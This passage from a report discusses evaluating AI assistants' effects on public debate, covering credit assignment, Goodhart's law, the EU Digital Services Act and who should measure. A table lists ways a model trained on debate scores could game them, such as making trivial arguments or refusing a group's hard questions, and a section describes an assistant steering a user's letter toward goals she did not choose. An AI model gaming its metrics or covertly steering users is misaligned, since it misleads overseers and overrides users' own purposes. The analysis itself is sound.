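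ImpactBench avoids this choice by not imposing a single weighting, and its tests show that changing the weights can change how similar models rank. For public debate, the choice of weights is a political question. Owen and Smith's priority rule would give a special say to the people who stood to lose, but the wheelchair users can't exercise that say if the only published figure is 70.

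## Who should run such evaluations, and should the scores shape training?

A developer that measures how its assistant affects public debate can use the results to monitor changes, to set limits that require someone to act when the results cross them, or to train the next model to score higher. A measure that is good enough for monitoring can still do damage as a training target.

A measure used for monitoring only has to track changes in the debate most of the time. If the number of distinct arguments in letters to a council falls sharply, someone reads the letters to find out why, and loses an afternoon if it was a false alarm.

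Limits need more care, because people must decide in advance what response each level triggers. A council might agree, for example, to go back to reading every comment if its summaries lose more than a fifth of the rare points. Some measures will cross their limits by chance. A company that checked six measures in 50 regions every month would run 3,600 tests a year, and at the usual 5 percent significance level about 180 of them would signal a change when nothing had happened. Waiting for two bad months in a row would cut that to about nine, if the errors are independent, but would also delay the response to a real problem.

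Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend safety thresholds triggered by a model's capabilities. A developer can test those capabilities before release, but can't learn from such tests whether a planning office is keeping up with its mail.

### Which answer deserves the credit?

Training is the hardest use of these scores. A reward model scores a reply within moments, but an effect on public debate may take a year to appear, and thousands of other replies, other companies' models, the local paper and an election all contribute to it. It is therefore hard to work out which replies produced the effect, an example of what AI researchers call the credit assignment problem.

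Suppose an assistant gives a town 10,000 replies about the flats in a year, and together they raise some score for the town's debate by 2 points, or 0.0002 points per reply. Suppose also that scores differ between towns for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the sample-size formula used for the social media trials, a developer would need 98 towns per group to detect the effect of all the replies together. To detect the effect of one reply, it would need 9.8 billion towns per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number of towns needed. The developer could therefore test which of two versions of its assistant is better, but it could make only about one such comparison a year, and preference training uses many thousands.

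One way round this is to score replies in batches. If eight of ten replies to people who oppose the flats are about rents and two are about the step-free path, the effective number of arguments is 1.47. The developer can credit each reply with the amount by which that number would fall if the reply were missing, which gives 0.22 for a reply about the path and −0.06 for one about rents. Training on these credits would push the assistant towards the neglected argument without a year's wait. But the batch contains only what the assistant wrote, and the variety of the town's debate still depends on which arguments people take up.

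### When the measure becomes the target

If an eleventh reply argued that the flats would upset the market's pigeons, it would earn a credit of 0.28, more than the 0.24 that each reply about the path would then get. A model trained on this score would learn to make trivial arguments like this one.

Using the scores in training would make them subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. This can happen to the scores without anyone cheating, because training reinforces whatever raises them, and improving the debate is seldom the easiest way to do that.

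| Measure | A way to raise the score without improving the debate |
|---|---|
| Effective number of arguments | Hand out feeble arguments that nobody else is making |
| How often a second assistant repeats a mistake | Make different mistakes instead of fewer |
| How many people can state their opponents' case | Give everyone the same paragraph to memorise |
| Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | Teach each side a ready-made list of reasons that matches its choice |
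| Share of points that survive summarising | Name every point in three words and drop the reasons |
| Accuracy for the worst-served group | Refuse that group's difficult questions |
| Bridging and discourse-quality scores | Make every text courteous and vague |

Using several measures together helps because one can reveal a problem that another misses. Pigeon letters would raise the variety score, but an evaluator could see from the council's responses that the committee had stopped answering them. A developer can also keep one measure out of training and use it as a check, though the check weakens once the developer starts using it to choose models. If a team tests 100 equally good versions with a measure whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will appear about 2.5 points better than average, and the team will need a fresh measurement to find out that it is no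 better than the rest.

### Who gave the company this job?

Suppose a developer solved all these technical problems. The stallholder asks for a letter about parking. The council already has 300 letters about parking, so the assistant steers her towards writing about the step-free path, which she also cares about. Her letter is honest and the committee learns more from it. Even so, the developer has used her request to serve a purpose she didn't choose and may not know about.

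She might also have reasons to reject that purpose. Three hundred letters making the same point can be a show of strength, and if a campaign wants one, an assistant that spreads its supporters across six topics works against it. Agonists and deliberative theorists disagree about what a good debate looks like. A company that trains its assistant towards one answer settles that disagreement for users who can't vote it out, in every country where it operates.

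The usual reply is that developers already have this influence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that reward models, safety filters and personalisation all affect which viewpoints an assistant expresses and whose values it carries into public institutions. Two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness, perhaps by accident. If training shapes debate anyway, measuring the effect seems better than ignoring it.

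This argument makes a convincing case for measuring an assistant's effects on public deliberation, but it doesn't fully justify training the assistant to steer them. A council that widens a road ought to count how many people now pass the market, but that duty doesn't give it the right to plan the road to keep customers away from a rival market. Accidental effects may also pull in different directions, while training toward a target pushes every reply the same way, and whoever gains control of the company can change the target. However, an accidental effect can be just as uniform, and larger if nobody is looking for it.

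One test is whether the influence still works after the assistant explains it to the user. The assistant could tell the stallholder that 300 people have written about parking and nobody has mentioned the path, then ask which she wants to write about. This gives her useful information and leaves the choice to her. If the council publishes the comments it receives, the assistant can get this information from them without the company looking at other people's chats.

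The reply is also stronger where the company would be undoing an effect of its own training. If a reward model favours common arguments merely because they are common, correcting that bias looks more like a repair than a political programme. But someone still has to decide how much variety is enough, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect such corrections to involve trade-offs.

### What European law requires

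Some companies already have a legal duty to study their effects on public debate. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, they must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which deal with elections. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The Commission can fine a company up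 to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Act requires a company to look for ways its service damages civic discourse, but not to improve that discourse, which avoids part of the legitimacy problem. But the Act doesn't define civic discourse. Liberties' *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse* proposes starting from the features of civic discourse that a well-functioning democracy needs, and deliberative theory is an obvious place to look for them.

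On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March, according to Hajdari's (2026) *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so the new duties had not yet begun in early December 2026.

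It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives an example based on Politico's reporting: a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could be covered as one of the service's "related systems", to which Article 34 extends. In the market dispute, a search for news about the site would be covered, but help with the stallholder's letter might not be, even though much of what people ask assistants for in politics is help with writing.

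The Act covers assistants built into other services as part of those services. Google's (2025) risk assessment of Search includes a section on AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. In April 2026 AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, referred a complaint from newspaper publishers about AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode to the Commission (*Delibera n. 104/26/CONS*, 2026).

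### What companies have reported

The assessments published so far contain little that would help an evaluator. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European pro-democracy groups Liberties and EPD, examines the reports that Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors" such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and said much less about their own ranking systems. They treated civic discourse largely as a matter of protecting elections from disinformation. They listed many countermeasures but gave no baseline figures, no measure of the variety of content users saw, and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

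Liberties and EPD rated Meta "very weak", and Google and LinkedIn "weak", on whether outsiders could check that their measures worked. These are campaigners' judgments, and the Commission may know more because companies may remove confidential material before publication. The regulators haven't set a clear standard either. In their first joint report, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, expressly declined to give guidance or judge compliance. European Board for Digital Services (2026) expected revised election guidelines before the end of the year.

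The 2026 reports have started to come out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that child safety dominates them and that companies now consider generative AI across all kinds of harm. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but didn't make clear whether that was all of its AI-generated videos or a small part. Scott and Jahangir tracked four topics across 12 services: guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. An assistant that narrowed the range of arguments people made in a town wouldn't obviously belong under any of them.

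The European Commission has shown that it will act on harm that builds up gradually. In November 2026, it objected to a TikTok design that keeps recommending similar videos to people who watch content about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Each video might be acceptable alone. The Commission faults TikTok both for assessing this risk inadequately and for doing too little about it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The finding is preliminary and concerns the effect of many videos on one user's mental health, which is easier to trace than an effect on residents who never opened the app.

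### Who should do the measuring?

Developers can run these evaluations in ways no outsider can match, because they have the conversations, know when each model changed, and can randomly assign versions to users or regions. But developers also choose what to publish, and a company that finds its product is drawing people away from local forums has a strong incentive to keep looking until it finds a more favorable result. Bringing in outside academics, as Meta did for its election studies, only partly solves this problem.

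Outside researchers can test assistants' answers without permission. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) summarises a study in which Liberties put structured prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election and often got unreliable or inconsistent guidance. Researchers can also survey residents and collect published letters, but they can't see who used an assistant, what they used it for, or which version they used.

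Article 40 of the Act could help with that. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that researchers vetted by regulators can request data from a designated company to study systemic risks or check its countermeasures. Others, including researchers at non-profits, have a right to publicly accessible data on the service. That right is useful for studying social networks, where posts are public, but it will yield little from ChatGPT, where most people talk in private. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. For the market dispute, a vetted researcher might ask for monthly counts, by region, of the arguments that ChatGPT put into planning letters, without any resident's name or text.

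Regulators can compel companies to hand over data and fine those that refuse. But they are a poor choice for defining healthy debate, because governments are themselves a subject of debate. Giving a ministry the power to order an assistant to reduce "divisive" arguments would be a clear case of institutional domination. It is safer for a regulator to check whether a company measured what it promised to measure and responded to the result.

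That leaves the choice of criteria and weights, which a citizens' panel could help make. A randomly chosen group could hear from the wheelchair users, the traders and people looking for flats, then decide how much a lost minority point should count against a gain in variety. In a partial precedent from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. But the participants voted online on short statements, whereas a panel would study the issues for weeks, and Americans can't settle the matter for Senegal. A panel can also be ignored, like any other small forum. The company would need to publish an answer to each recommendation, and a regulator would probably have to require it.

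### Should assistants try to improve the debate?

Some researchers want developers to do more than avoid harm. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, call for AI systems that support deliberation and want evaluators to judge them by the quality of discourse instead of by engagement. They think AI could cheaply summarise thousands of contributions, moderate discussion and prompt people to reflect, even in very large groups. Marchal and colleagues at Google want AI agents to respect collective as well as individual standards of knowledge, and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own abilities.

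Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer validation to challenge, but they put the conditions for good deliberation ahead of users' satisfaction. That is easier to defend on a platform built for deliberation, such as Pol.is, where people have come to discuss an issue and can see the rules. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant for a letter hasn't agreed to be challenged. Enríquez and colleagues also want AI kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions, and they think it should make information easier to access without deliberating for people.

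The case for restraint rests on users' freedom and on how little anyone can predict about these effects. Even the expert-designed feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely reduced polarization. A company that tried to repair public debate through billions of replies could easily get it wrong everywhere at once. Restraint also has a drawback, because an assistant that flatters people because they reward flattery is already shaping the debate, and a company that leaves it alone is choosing to let that continue.

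Much of what both camps want can be justified to the person asking. Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as if they were independent. An assistant that tells the young man that his five articles all rely on one press release helps both him and the town. The same is true of correcting errors, describing opponents fairly and keeping a user's own reasons in her letter. A developer can train directly for these behaviors, and use the system-level measures to decide which faults to fix first and to check whether the fixes worked.

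Variety is a difficult case because no individual user is owed an unusual argument. If two arguments would serve the stallholder equally well, the assistant can choose between them at random, which keeps both in circulation without disadvantaging her. Often one will suit her slightly better, and then her interest conflicts with the town's. The assistant can show her both and let her choose, but if nearly everyone chooses the argument about rents, the council will still receive many letters making it.
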